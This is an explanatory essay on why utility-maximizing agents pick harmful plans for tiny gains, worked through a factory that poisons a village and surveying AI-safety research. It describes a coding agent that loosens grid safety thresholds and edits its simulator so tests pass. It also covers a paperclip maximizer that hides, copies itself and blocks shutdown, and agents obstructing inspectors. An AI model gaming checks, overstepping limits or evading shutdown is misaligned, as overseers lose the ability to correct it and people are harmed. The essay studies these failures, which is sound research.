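# How maximizing agents choose harmful plans for very small gains

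## What does it mean for an AI to do harm for a tiny gain?

In decision theory and AI safety research, a maximizer is an agent that always chooses the plan with the highest score, however small its lead. It can therefore do great harm for a tiny gain. If a plan that poisons a village scores slightly higher than the best plan that leaves the village alone, and the poisoning doesn't lower the score, the agent will poison the village even if it has no hostility toward the villagers.

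An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. A plan seldom guarantees a single outcome, so the agent scores the plan by its expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability under that plan.

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

A plan with an equal chance of yielding 90 or 110 has an expected utility of 100, the same as a plan that yields 100 for sure. The maximizer calculates the expected utility of every available plan and picks the plan with the highest, an operation called argmax. The margin is the expected utility of the best harmful plan minus that of the best harmless one. Whenever the margin is above zero, the maximizer picks the harmful plan.

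In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build a formal model of AI catastrophe. A designer has preferences over outcomes that are too complex to write down in full, so the agent works with a reward function (their term for utility) that only approximates them. The agent knows how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist because the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how it came about. They contrast these objectives with ones that evaluate the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. A consequentialist objective can count sick villagers as a bad outcome, but only if that judgment came from the designer or the training data.

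A means is something an agent brings about because it helps to produce what the agent is after. A side effect is a result the agent foresees but does not bring about for the sake of its goal. When somebody mows the lawn to get short grass, the spinning blade is a means and the noise is a side effect, even though the noise is certain. Philosophers often illustrate the distinction with two bombers, who also appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. The terror bomber kills civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber hits a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Many people judge the terror bomber more harshly, in line with the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harm intended as a means or an end is harder to justify than equal harm that is only foreseen.

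### A factory with three plans

Suppose an AI runs a factory, and its utility is the factory's output. The neighbours' health doesn't count, and the AI faces no fines or lawsuits for pollution. The factory produces toxic waste, and its trucks use a road that passes a village. For simplicity, assume that each plan's result is certain, so its expected utility equals its output.

| Plan | What happens to the waste | Villagers | Output | Source of the extra 0.01 |
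|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The factory treats it | Healthy | 100.00 | none |
| B | The factory dumps it and saves the power that treatment would use | Ill | 100.01 | The saved power |
| C | The factory releases it, at the same cost as treating it | Ill | 100.01 | The sick villagers stay at home and leave the road clear for trucks |

B and C should each be compared with A. In both comparisons the margin is 0.01, or one part in ten thousand, and a maximizer poisons the village. B and C are worth exactly the same by the agent's own measure.

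Plans B and C differ in how the illness relates to the gain. In plan B the illness is a side effect. The factory saves power by not treating the waste, and output would still be 100.01 if the villagers were immune to the poison. In plan C the illness causes the gain by keeping the villagers off the road, where they would slow the trucks. If they were immune, output would fall to 100.00, the same as in plan A, and the agent would have no reason to prefer releasing the waste to treating it.

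So plan B looks like a clear case of a side effect. Plan C is harder to classify. The illness seems to be a means, since it does something useful for the agent and the agent picks the plan because of it. But it adds only 0.01 of the plan's 100.01 units, and the factory would produce the other 100 even if the villagers stayed healthy. The illness only tips the choice between two otherwise equal plans, so it is hard to say whether it is a means in the full sense, as the terror bomber's victims are. Part of the difficulty is old, because critics of double effect have long complained that the line between means and side effect is hard to draw even for human agents.

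### What AI researchers call a side effect

The AI literature uses the term "side effects" in its own way, which does not distinguish between the two plans. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced "negative side effects" as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its example is a robot that gets reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. A designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could also break electrical sockets, walls and too many other things to list. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest. Amodei and colleagues therefore warn that the agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand."

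That describes plan B and plan C equally well. In both, the designer cared about output and forgot the village, and the village got sick for a gain of a hundredth of a unit. Amodei and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to penalize the agent according to how much its plan changes the world compared with what would have happened had it stayed passive. This penalty would also treat the plans alike, provided that it covers illness at all. For an engineer who wants to prevent the harm, treating them alike may be sensible.

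*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small simulated environments for testing safety problems, uses a slightly different wording that separates plan B from plan C. It describes side effects as effects unrelated to the agent's main objective. Only the illness in plan B fits that description, because the illness in plan C helps output by making the trucks run faster. Someone reading these works together can easily conclude that the field has already classified harm like plan C's as a side effect, but the broader usage doesn't address whether it is one.

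### Reckless agents and power-seeking agents

The classification matters because researchers have two rather different pictures of how AI might cause a catastrophe, and they split along roughly this line.

On the power-seeking account, the danger comes from agents that try to gain control over people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a careful version of this account, about highly capable systems that make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world accurate enough to represent what gaining and keeping power would do for them. The hypothesis is that such systems have a reason to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts the result with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Contamination from a meltdown is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup, whereas an agent that seeks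 power works against the people who want to stop it. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and later at more than 10, while calling the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

*Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of stories about how AI could lead to existential catastrophe, includes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's version of the argument for how a maximizer comes to choose a harmful plan. Shah imagines a program that generates all possible plans, predicts the consequences of each, scores those consequences on some metric and executes the plan with the highest score. (A real system could not do that much computation, so the claim is that a trained system would approximate such a program.) Suppose the metric is the number of paperclips in the world, and the program compares three plans. The first, printing gibberish forever,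 adds no paperclips. The second, ordering paperclips with the designer's money, adds about a million before somebody notices and switches the system off. The third is to behave well while secretly looking for software flaws, then copy itself to other data centres and make sure that humans cannot turn it off. The program chooses the third plan because it adds an astronomical number of paperclips.

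The agents in Shah's paperclip example and the factory example choose plans by the same procedure, but the harmful plan wins by very different margins. In Shah's example, it wins by an enormous amount because it takes control away from people. In the factory, it wins by only 0.01, and it harms people's health without taking control away from them.

On the reckless account, AI systems destroy things while pursuing another goal, without seeking power over anyone. The same survey retells a story by the researcher Andrew Critch in which automated companies compete to maximize production. They sell people wonderful goods at very low prices while gradually using up or destroying things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until humans can no longer survive. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* classifies Critch's story as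 a case of firms pursuing short-term profit and ignoring harm to outsiders, which is also common in firms run by people. The companies in the story defend themselves well, so they are not entirely passive, but the deaths do not increase their production.

Marklund and colleagues give a more technical example. A coding agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes its tests. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. As in plan B, the agent gains from the action and would gain nothing from the harm, but here the harm is a risk rather than a certainty. Marklund and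 colleagues stress that a reckless catastrophe, in their sense, takes a very competent agent, because one that acted at random would struggle to get a single change to the code accepted.

Arguments about human extinction often mix the two accounts. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI will probably be lethal, gives several reasons why an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them. It might enclose the sun to collect its energy, freezing the Earth and killing people as a by-product, as in plan B. It might burn living things, including people, for fuel, using their bodies as a resource. Or it might kill people to protect its own position, because they could build a rival AI. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the amounts at stake are minute. He guessed that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth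 more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would slow its expansion by perhaps a month. He thought other causes of mass death, such as conflict between AI systems, were more likely. If his estimates are anywhere near right, the margin of 0.01 in 100 is far larger than the gain from killing humans, and the question of what to say about harm done for almost nothing also arises outside invented factory examples.

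Plan C doesn't fit either account well. It is not power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, because the agent doesn't end up governing the villagers or escaping its owners' control. It is not clearly reckless either, because a reckless agent disregards harm that is of no use to it, and here the harm is useful. Whether plan C counts as power-seeking also depends on what "power" means, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) complains that arguments about power-seeking AI rarely make this clear. Some of these arguments are about the disempowerment of humanity, while in a leading theorem about power-seeking, power means the ability to achieve a range of goals. A clear road slightly increases what the factory can do, so plan C might count as a very small instance of power-seeking under the broader definition, but not under the narrower one.

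The two plans also differ in how the agent would treat a doctor who came to the village and started curing people. Under plan B, the agent would have no reason to interfere, because output stays at 100.01 whether the villagers are ill or well. Under plan C, every recovery puts somebody back on the road. A maximizer would therefore keep the doctor out if doing so used up less than the 0.01 it would otherwise lose. It would then be working against the people trying to repair the damage, which is what Carlsmith fears from agents that seek power. Plan B is not altogether safe either, because an inspector who tried to stop the dumping would threaten the saved power, and the agent would have the same 0.01 reason to obstruct the inspector.

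Plan C raises two questions. The first is whether the harm is a means to the agent's goal or a side effect, given that the illness is useful but contributes almost nothing. The answer affects whether a similar catastrophe would be instrumental or merely reckless. The second is what happens if the agent chooses plans in a milder way. It might care slightly about the villagers, accept any plan that is good enough, or pick at random from among the best plans, as a design called a quantilizer does. With any of these changes, the agent might spare the village, or it might still poison it but for a different reason.

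## Why would a maximizer do serious harm for a very small gain?

The argument that a maximizer would poison the village has three premises:

1. The agent takes the plan with the highest expected utility.
2. The harm has no weight of its own in that utility. It changes the score only if it helps or hinders something else that counts.
3. Some harmful plan has a higher expected utility than every harmless plan.

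Therefore the agent takes a harmful plan, however small the margin, because the size of the margin appears in none of the premises.

A maximizer could choose a harmful plan even if the harm had some weight in its score, because the plan's other benefits could outweigh the harm. Such a small benefit is enough here because the harm has no weight. If illness in the village took one unit off the score, dumping the waste would score 99.01 and the agent would treat the waste instead. MIRI, a research institute that works on AI alignment, gives the example of a maximizer that trades on the stock market to make money, without regard for whether it causes a crash. A crash matters to that agent only if it affects the winnings.

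### What the common objections deny

A maximizer that gives a harm no weight will cause it for any gain, however small. Many people doubt this at first because almost no person would do something so terrible for so little. But people refrain only because they care about each other's suffering or don't bother to pursue tiny gains. Anyone who expects an AI to refrain too is assuming that it gives the harm some weight or that it isn't a maximizer.

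Some critics deny maximization outright. A trained system may follow habits that it picked up in training, without comparing all the plans open to it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper about simplified objectives, notes that utility maximization is a controversial model of AI systems. The premise matters most when margins are small, as a softer kind of optimizer shows. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe one that shifts probability gradually towards options with higher utility. Applied to plans, its rule is

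P(plan) ∝ p(plan) × e^(k × U(plan))

where p is the plan's starting probability and k is the agent's optimizing power. Suppose that treating and dumping the waste are the only options and start out equally likely. With k = 1, the agent dumps the waste just over 50 per cent of the time, so the margin of 0.01 hardly matters. With k = 1,000, dumping is about 22,000 times as likely as treatment. A strict maximizer is the limit of this process, where any positive margin is decisive.

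Another objection is that the harmful plan wouldn't score highest, because the factory's owners would face fines and lawsuits, somebody would switch the AI off, or hurting people is usually more trouble than it's worth. The factory example assumes there are no fines or lawsuits, but in practice they could easily lower the plan's score by more than 0.01 if the agent expects to be caught. How often a harmful plan scores highest also depends on how many plans the agent compares and how noisy its scores are.

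Designers could add the villagers' health to the score, which would remove the premise about weight. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch an objective against a failure they have identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent must have on its list, since most will turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

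The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned a poisoned village is bad would learn nothing about a poisoned town. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that it would probably still need an enormous amount of information. But this version allows no generalization between groups. A system that had learned that people generally dislike illness might need far less information.

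### Small changes in the score can change the whole plan

A small change in what an agent values makes only a small difference to the utility it can attain. If the utility of every plan shifts by at most e, the best attainable utility also shifts by at most e, because the plan that used to be best loses at most e and no plan can now exceed the old maximum by more than e. Even someone who accepts the premises may doubt the argument because they expect a small change in values to make only a small difference to what happens, too.

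Small changes in the scores can still change which plan the agent chooses. In the factory example, if the score for treatment rises from 100.00 to 100.006 and the scores of both poisonous plans fall from 100.01 to 100.004, the agent treats the waste. The best attainable utility falls by only 0.004, but the village is healthy instead of ill. In general, changing each score by at most e can raise one plan's score by e and lower its rival's by e, which is enough to reverse any margin below 2e.

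*Optimization Amplifies*, an essay on the role of mathematics in AI alignment, illustrates the jump with random numbers between 0 and 1. Someone draws ten numbers and picks the one furthest from 0.499. The result is usually close to 0 or 1, and replacing 0.499 with 0.501 makes little difference. But if the person draws enormously many numbers, some will lie extremely close to each end of the range. The number furthest from 0.499 will then almost certainly be near 1, and the number furthest from 0.501 near 0, so raising 0.499 by just 0.002 moves the result from one end of the range to the other.

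If an agent's objective is wrong by only a small amount on every plan, maximizing it causes the designer only a small loss. Suppose the agent's score for each plan is within e of the plan's value to the designer. The agent's chosen plan scores at least as high as the designer's favourite. The favourite's score is at most e too low and the chosen plan's score is at most e too high, so the designer loses at most 2e. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a more general bound, which depends on whether the score is accurate for at least one good plan and on the largest amount by which it overrates any plan.

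In the factory example, the agent scores dumping far too highly. Suppose the designer would value a working factory beside a poisoned village at −1,000. The agent scores it at 100.01, an error of 1,100.01, although it scores treating the waste exactly right. The difference between the plans is tiny only by the agent's measure. The example depends on the agent making a large error about at least one plan and ranking that plan slightly ahead of the other.

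Such errors can be hard to find because the objective may be correct almost everywhere else. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent's values are the same except that it values the crash at 1, so it causes the crash. It would do the same if it valued the crash at 0.9001. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people value some states more than others but consider none perfect, one misjudged state can be enough to produce the worst possible result. In a continuous world, the error can occupy a region so small that the objective passes any test that tolerates some disagreement.

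These theorems prove that such objectives exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the objective they construct for the continuous case as not particularly natural.

### Why the agent doesn't stop at a little harm

So far the factory has had to treat all of its waste or none. Suppose instead that it can dump any amount w between 0 and 1,000 tonnes, and that

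output = 100 + 0.00001w

Each tonne of waste dumped adds the same amount to output, so the agent dumps all 1,000 tonnes and raises output by 0.01 units. If it stopped at 10 tonnes, it would spare the village 99 per cent of the waste and give up only 0.0099 units of output. But it dumps the rest because its objective gives weight to that small gain and none to sparing the village.

Dumping might become less efficient as the amount grows, perhaps because the pipes clog. Suppose that

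output = 100 + 0.00001w − 0.00000001w²

An extra tonne now adds 0.00001 − 0.00000002w, which reaches zero at w = 500. The agent therefore dumps 500 tonnes, for a gain of 0.0025. Dividing both coefficients by a million would cut the gain to 2.5 billionths of a unit, but the best amount would still be 500 tonnes, because it depends only on the ratio between the coefficients. The amount of harm therefore can't be inferred from the size of the gain. With a formula of this shape, the agent dumps no waste only if the first tonne brings no net gain.

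The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, the optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The optimizer doesn't always choose an extreme, as the two formulas show. Maximizing the straight-line formula pushes the waste to its limit, while maximizing the curved one stops halfway. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argued that designers will find it increasingly difficult to specify objectives completely and correctly, and proposed a new model of AI in which the machine is uncertain about the true objective.

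*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether Russell's claim holds when the objective is an ordinary target. An AI that makes as many widgets as possible has a reason to take over the world. One that should make exactly 15 might just run the factory efficiently. But suppose its utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected utility is then

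−variance(v) − (average(v) − 15)²

Hitting the target on average eliminates only the second term. The agent can still gain by making the number of widgets more predictable, for instance by building spare capacity or removing people who might interfere.

The same thing could happen near the village. Suppose the target is 100 units of output, and traffic makes output 99.9 on half of all days and 100.1 on the others. The average is 100, but the variance is 0.01. If illness emptied the road and output held steady at 100, expected utility would rise by 0.01, the same margin as before.

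### A theorem about omitted variables

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's point into a theorem. In the paper's model, the world has attributes, such as health or output, and people prefer more of each. The agent's objective includes some but not all of these attributes. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor. The attributes compete for limited resources, so reducing any one frees resources that could increase another.

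They prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its score ends up at its minimum. Suppose health, an omitted attribute, were still above its minimum in that state. The agent could reduce health slightly, use the freed resources to increase output slightly, and get a higher score, so that state could not have been the best available. This holds however small the increase in output is.

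The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that people's health competes with the AI's goals. In the straight-line formula, every tonne of treatment uses power that could go into production, so health goes as low as the factory can push it. In the curved formula, dumping beyond 500 tonnes no longer frees anything useful, so the assumption fails and health stays above that minimum. Anyone who doubts that health always competes with an AI's goals is therefore doubting a premise of the theorem. That premise corresponds to the premise that a harmful plan scores highest.

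The result also doesn't by itself imply that people end up worse off, since a higher output might compensate them. To show that they do, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a second theorem with a stronger condition. For any given level of human utility, the feasible states above that level must form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, the agent eventually drives human utility below any chosen level. They also consider a worst case in which the agent destroys an arbitrarily large amount of an omitted attribute for an infinitesimal gain, and the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. They regard this case as unsatisfying and go on to study agents that don't waste resources, for which a well-chosen objective can make people better off for a while.

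Neth shows how much the outcome depends on the floors, the lowest levels to which the things people value can fall. In his example, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit them by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2, even though no beauty remains. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although the same failure can occur with such functions.

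Neth proposes a simpler condition. If some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today, then full optimization leaves people worse off. The condition seems reasonable for a village's health, at least if the floor is death. But like the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Neth's result concerns where optimization ends up, not how long the agent takes to get there.

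### Exact ties

If dumping the waste saved no power, plans A and B would both score 100.00, and maximization would give the agent no reason to prefer one over the other. Formal models break such ties with a stipulated rule. Marklund and colleagues put all the possible probability distributions over outcomes in a fixed numbered list, and their agent takes whichever of the tied distributions comes first.

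Cross and colleagues describe a gradual optimizer under which tied plans keep the ratio of their starting probabilities, however powerful the agent becomes. If dumping started out a hundred times less likely than treatment, it would stay that way. Other optimizers in the same framework may put all the probability on a single plan, so Cross and colleagues call an objective catastrophic only if every optimizer would bring about the worst result. An objective therefore avoids the label if a harmless plan ties for first place, though some optimizers might still choose the harmful plan.

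An agent's indifference to the villagers is therefore not enough to make it poison them. The poisoning, or something that comes with it, has to help the agent achieve its goal. But a tie between dumping and treatment gives the villagers very little protection, because a difference of a billionth of a unit in either direction would break it.

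## How likely is it that the harmful plan scores highest?

The argument about the village depends on some harmful plan scoring higher than every harmless one. One reason to expect this is that a capable agent compares a huge number of plans, and a wide search finds things that almost never turn up by chance. In *Optimization Amplifies*, the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant illustrates this with random numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He puts the chance that a single number exceeds 4 at about 0.006 per cent, but the largest of a great many such numbers will almost certainly exceed 4.

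The 0.006 per cent figure is twice what it should be, because it is the chance of a number more than 4 away from zero in either direction. The chance of a number above 4 is about 0.003 per cent. The argument still holds, because about 32 in a million numbers should exceed 4, and the chance that none does is less than one in ten trillion.

Searching for the plan with the highest utility does not by itself make a harmful choice more likely. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful, and harm is unrelated to utility. The best of a million plans then has a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, the same as a plan picked at random. A wide search favours harmful plans only if harm raises utility, and how strongly it favours them depends on how the plans are related to each other. The two calculations below show how much this matters, though they are derived from simple assumptions and are not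 measurements of any real agent.

### A million unrelated plans

Suppose the agent compares a million plans. Their utilities are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and every harmful plan gets a bonus of 0.01s. If s is one unit of output, the bonus is 0.01 units, as in the factory example.

The winner will usually lie nearly 5s above the average. At that height plans thin out quickly, and the number above any given level falls by about 5 per cent for each further 0.01s. The bonus lifts every harmful plan by 0.01s, so about 5 per cent more of them reach the top. Therefore

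odds that the winner is harmful ≈ odds without the bonus × e^(0.01 × 4.95) ≈ odds without the bonus × 1.05

where 4.95 is the rate at which the tail of the bell curve thins out at the top of a million draws. If half of all plans are harmful, the chance of a harmful winner rises from 50 per cent to about 51.2. If 1 per cent are harmful, it rises from 1 per cent to about 1.05.

The bonus has so little effect because the best of a million plans typically leads the runner-up by about 0.2s, which is twenty times the bonus. Even with a billion plans, the bonus raises the odds of a harmful winner by only a little over 6 per cent, and the agent would have to compare more than 10^1,000 plans for the bonus to double them. Wide search alone therefore barely amplifies a small gain, but it does amplify a large one. If half of the plans are harmful and the bonus is as large as the spread, the odds of a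 harmful winner are well over a hundred to one.

### Plans with a harmful twin

Now suppose that every harmless plan has a harmful version that differs only in adding the harm and the 0.01 of utility gained from it. The harmful version of the best harmless plan scores 0.01 more than that plan, so the highest-scoring plan is always harmful, however many plans the agent compares and however widely their utilities vary.

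The same reasoning applies to several harms at once. Suppose there are 20 separate ways to hurt the villagers, and each adds 0.01 to output whatever else the factory does. Any plan that leaves out one of these harms would score higher with it included. Of the roughly one million possible combinations (2^20), the agent therefore picks the one with all 20 harms, which produces 0.2 more output than the one with none.

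When harms interfere with each other, the agent won't necessarily choose them all. If illness already keeps the villagers off the road, a fence along the road adds nothing to output, so the agent has no reason to build one. Most ways of hurting people would also do nothing for a factory's output, or would take effort and lower it, so the agent leaves those out. But a single harm that raises output is enough to make the highest-scoring plan a harmful one. Suppose each possible harm has a 1 per cent chance of raising output, independently of the others. An agent with only one such option will probably have no use for it. An agent with 100 has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that helps (1 − 0.99^100), and an agent with 1,000 is almost certain to find one.

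I.e., having many options matters a great deal here, because the agent can add a useful harm to whatever plan it already likes best.

### Why ordinary plans have twins

Most plans consist of parts that an agent can change separately. An agent running a factory chooses suppliers, shifts, delivery routes and a way to dispose of waste, and it can combine dumping the waste with almost any choice about the rest. Replacing treatment with dumping turns a harmless plan into its harmful twin. The argument works as long as the best harmless plan has such a twin, even if some others don't.

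*The power of selection* (2022), a blog post, examines how much can be gained by selecting the components of a sum separately. Suppose a plan has 100 independent parts, each with a good option and a bad one, and the difference in utility between the two is the same for every part. There are about 10^30 possible plans. An agent that draws a million whole plans at random and keeps the best will typically get about 74 of the 100 parts right. An agent that compares the two options for each part gets all 100 right after 100 comparisons.

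A plan might also have to cover waste, where dumping scores 0.01 higher than treatment and the other parts matter much more. The agent that samples a million whole plans will hardly ever draw two that differ only in how they handle the waste. It chooses between plans that differ in dozens of ways, so the 0.01 rarely decides the choice, and it dumps the waste only slightly more than half the time. The agent that works part by part compares dumping with treatment directly and always dumps, as would an agent that compared all the plans. The calculation for unrelated plans therefore describes a rather poor optimizer, at least where plans divide into separate parts this easily.

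Some choices can't be split into separate decisions. If the factory's owners must build either beside a village or in a desert, the two sites will also differ in rent, labour and roads, so the harmful site will score higher or lower by far more than 0.01. But once they have built beside the village, somebody still has to make a separate decision about what to do with the waste.

### Do small gains get lost in noise?

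So far the agent has known the exact utility of every plan. A real agent has to estimate it, and an obvious objection is that a difference of 0.01 in 100 is too small to notice. Suppose the agent's estimate of the difference between two twins is right on average but has a normally distributed error with standard deviation r (the standard error). The harmful twin then wins with probability

P(harmful twin wins) = Φ(margin / r)

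where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal number falls below the given value. For a margin of 0.01:

| Standard error r | Chance that the harmful twin wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 84% |
| 0.001 | Nearly 100% |

The objection is right that a noisy agent doesn't reliably choose the harm, but the agent doesn't reliably avoid it either. With r = 0.1 and ten separate harms of this kind, each with its own independent error, the chance that the agent avoids all ten is 0.46^10, or about 0.04 per cent.

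Noise protects the village better if the agent treats small measured gains with suspicion. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. They give the standard rule for deciding when a measured gain is large enough to act on. If errors are independent, and the agent wants the largest expected improvement from this one decision, it should accept a change when the measured gain exceeds

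threshold = −m × r² / d²

where m is the average true effect of changes of that kind and d is the standard deviation of those effects. If most changes make things worse, m is negative and the threshold is above zero. Suppose that departures from the factory's normal procedure lower output by 0.05 on average, with d = 0.1. At r = 0.1 the threshold is 0.05, and dumping, with its true gain of 0.01, passes it about 34 per cent of the time instead of 54. At r = 0.01 the threshold falls to 0.0005 and dumping passes it 83 per cent of the time, almost as often as with no threshold at all. The agent was only ever cautious about its evidence, so the protection disappears as the evidence gets better.

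Better evaluators do have less noise, as the usual reply to the objection points out, but an agent that learns utilities by testing needs many more test items to reduce it. Hu and Tang note that a test with n items can only distinguish differences of about √(v/n) or more, where v is the variance per item, which was between about 0.03 and 0.2 in their runs. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point therefore takes between 300 and 2,000 items, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many. If the gain from killing everyone were anything like Paul Christiano's guess of a billionth to a trillionth more resources, no realistic amount of testing would detect it.

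An agent doesn't have to measure the whole output of two plans to know which is higher, though. Twins share almost everything, so most of what the agent gets wrong about one it also gets wrong about the other, and the errors cancel when it compares them. If each score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of the two twins have correlation ρ, then

r = σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

When σ = 1 and the errors are unrelated, r is 1.41 and the choice is close to a coin toss. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.99995, r falls to 0.01 and the harmful twin scores higher 84 per cent of the time. Hu and Tang also use correlated errors to reduce noise, on a smaller scale. They test each rewrite on the same items as the current instruction, so only items where the two get different results add noise.

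An agent that understands how the factory works may not need to test anything. If it knows that treating waste uses power and has no other effect on output, it knows that dumping helps, however tiny the saving. I expect this makes plan B (dumping to save power) fairly robust to noise. Plan C is less robust because its gain depends on a longer chain of causes. Sick villagers stay off the road, but ambulances might add traffic, so an agent that is unsure how much they add may not know whether the illness helps or hinders the trucks.

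When scores are noisy, a small gain can matter more among many plans than between two. Suppose a million plans are equally good except that half of them include the harm and its gain of 0.01, and each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The errors then have the same effect as the spread among unrelated plans. The winner is harmful about 51 per cent of the time with σ = 1, 62 per cent with σ = 0.1 and 99 per cent with σ = 0.01. For a single pair of twins with the same errors, the figures would be 50, 53 and 76 per cent. Garrabrant's amplification therefore applies to small gains, provided that nothing else separating the plans is much larger than the gain.

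### The optimizer's curse

Noise also tends to make the agent overestimate the plan it picks. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased, because an option is more likely to come first if its error is positive. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

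The problem is worst when the options are nearly equal. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, recalculated the disappointment for three options at different distances from each other:

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A gap of 0.2, a fifth of the standard deviation of the errors, barely reduces the disappointment. If an agent chooses between plans 0.01 apart and its errors are much larger than that, it will be too optimistic about whichever plan it picks.

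Hu and Tang recently measured the curse in language models. In a pre-registered experiment, they let models revise their instructions over many rounds, then compared the final score on the test used for selection with accuracy on 600 other questions. The selection score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test items, and still 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

An agent aware of the curse may still chase tiny gains, because overrating a plan is a different problem from choosing the wrong one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about randomized experiments, separates the two problems and finds that the best correction depends on which of them the decision maker cares about. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior expectations using Bayes' rule, which lowers high estimates. If the agent has the same expectations about both twins and the same amount of error in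 both scores, this correction brings the scores closer together without changing their order. The agent therefore still poisons the village, though it expects a smaller gain from doing so.

The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is almost exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by nearly 20 in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets fewer coins than the reliably labeled box holds.

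A simple way to allow for this is to subtract a multiple of each option's standard error from its estimate. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) discusses this rule and cites earlier work proving that always taking the highest raw estimate is suboptimal when the errors differ in size. Suppose the factory's agent subtracts one standard error, which is 0.05 for dumping and 0.02 for treatment. Dumping now scores 99.96 and treatment 99.98, so the agent treats the waste. But the rule penalizes whatever the agent knows least about, whether or not it is harmful. If the factory had dumped its waste for years and the treatment equipment were new, the same rule would favour dumping.

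An evaluator that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the option that scores highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, learns from randomized data and passes a check on separate data. The model still predicts a large benefit from the option it recommends, when the real benefit is zero. Its worst errors occur where it has little data, and optimization selects an option there. Because a maximizer acts on the estimated margin, an agent with this kind of error could poison the village for a gain that doesn't exist.

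## Do trained AI systems choose this way?

A language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities it learned in training, and an agent built on such a model acts by writing commands. The model doesn't list all possible plans, score them and take the best, but training might still make it behave as if it did. Developers usually finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. If a harmful plan earned slightly more reward than a harmless one, many rounds of this could in principle have the same effect as picking the plan with the highest reward.

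### How a small gap becomes long odds

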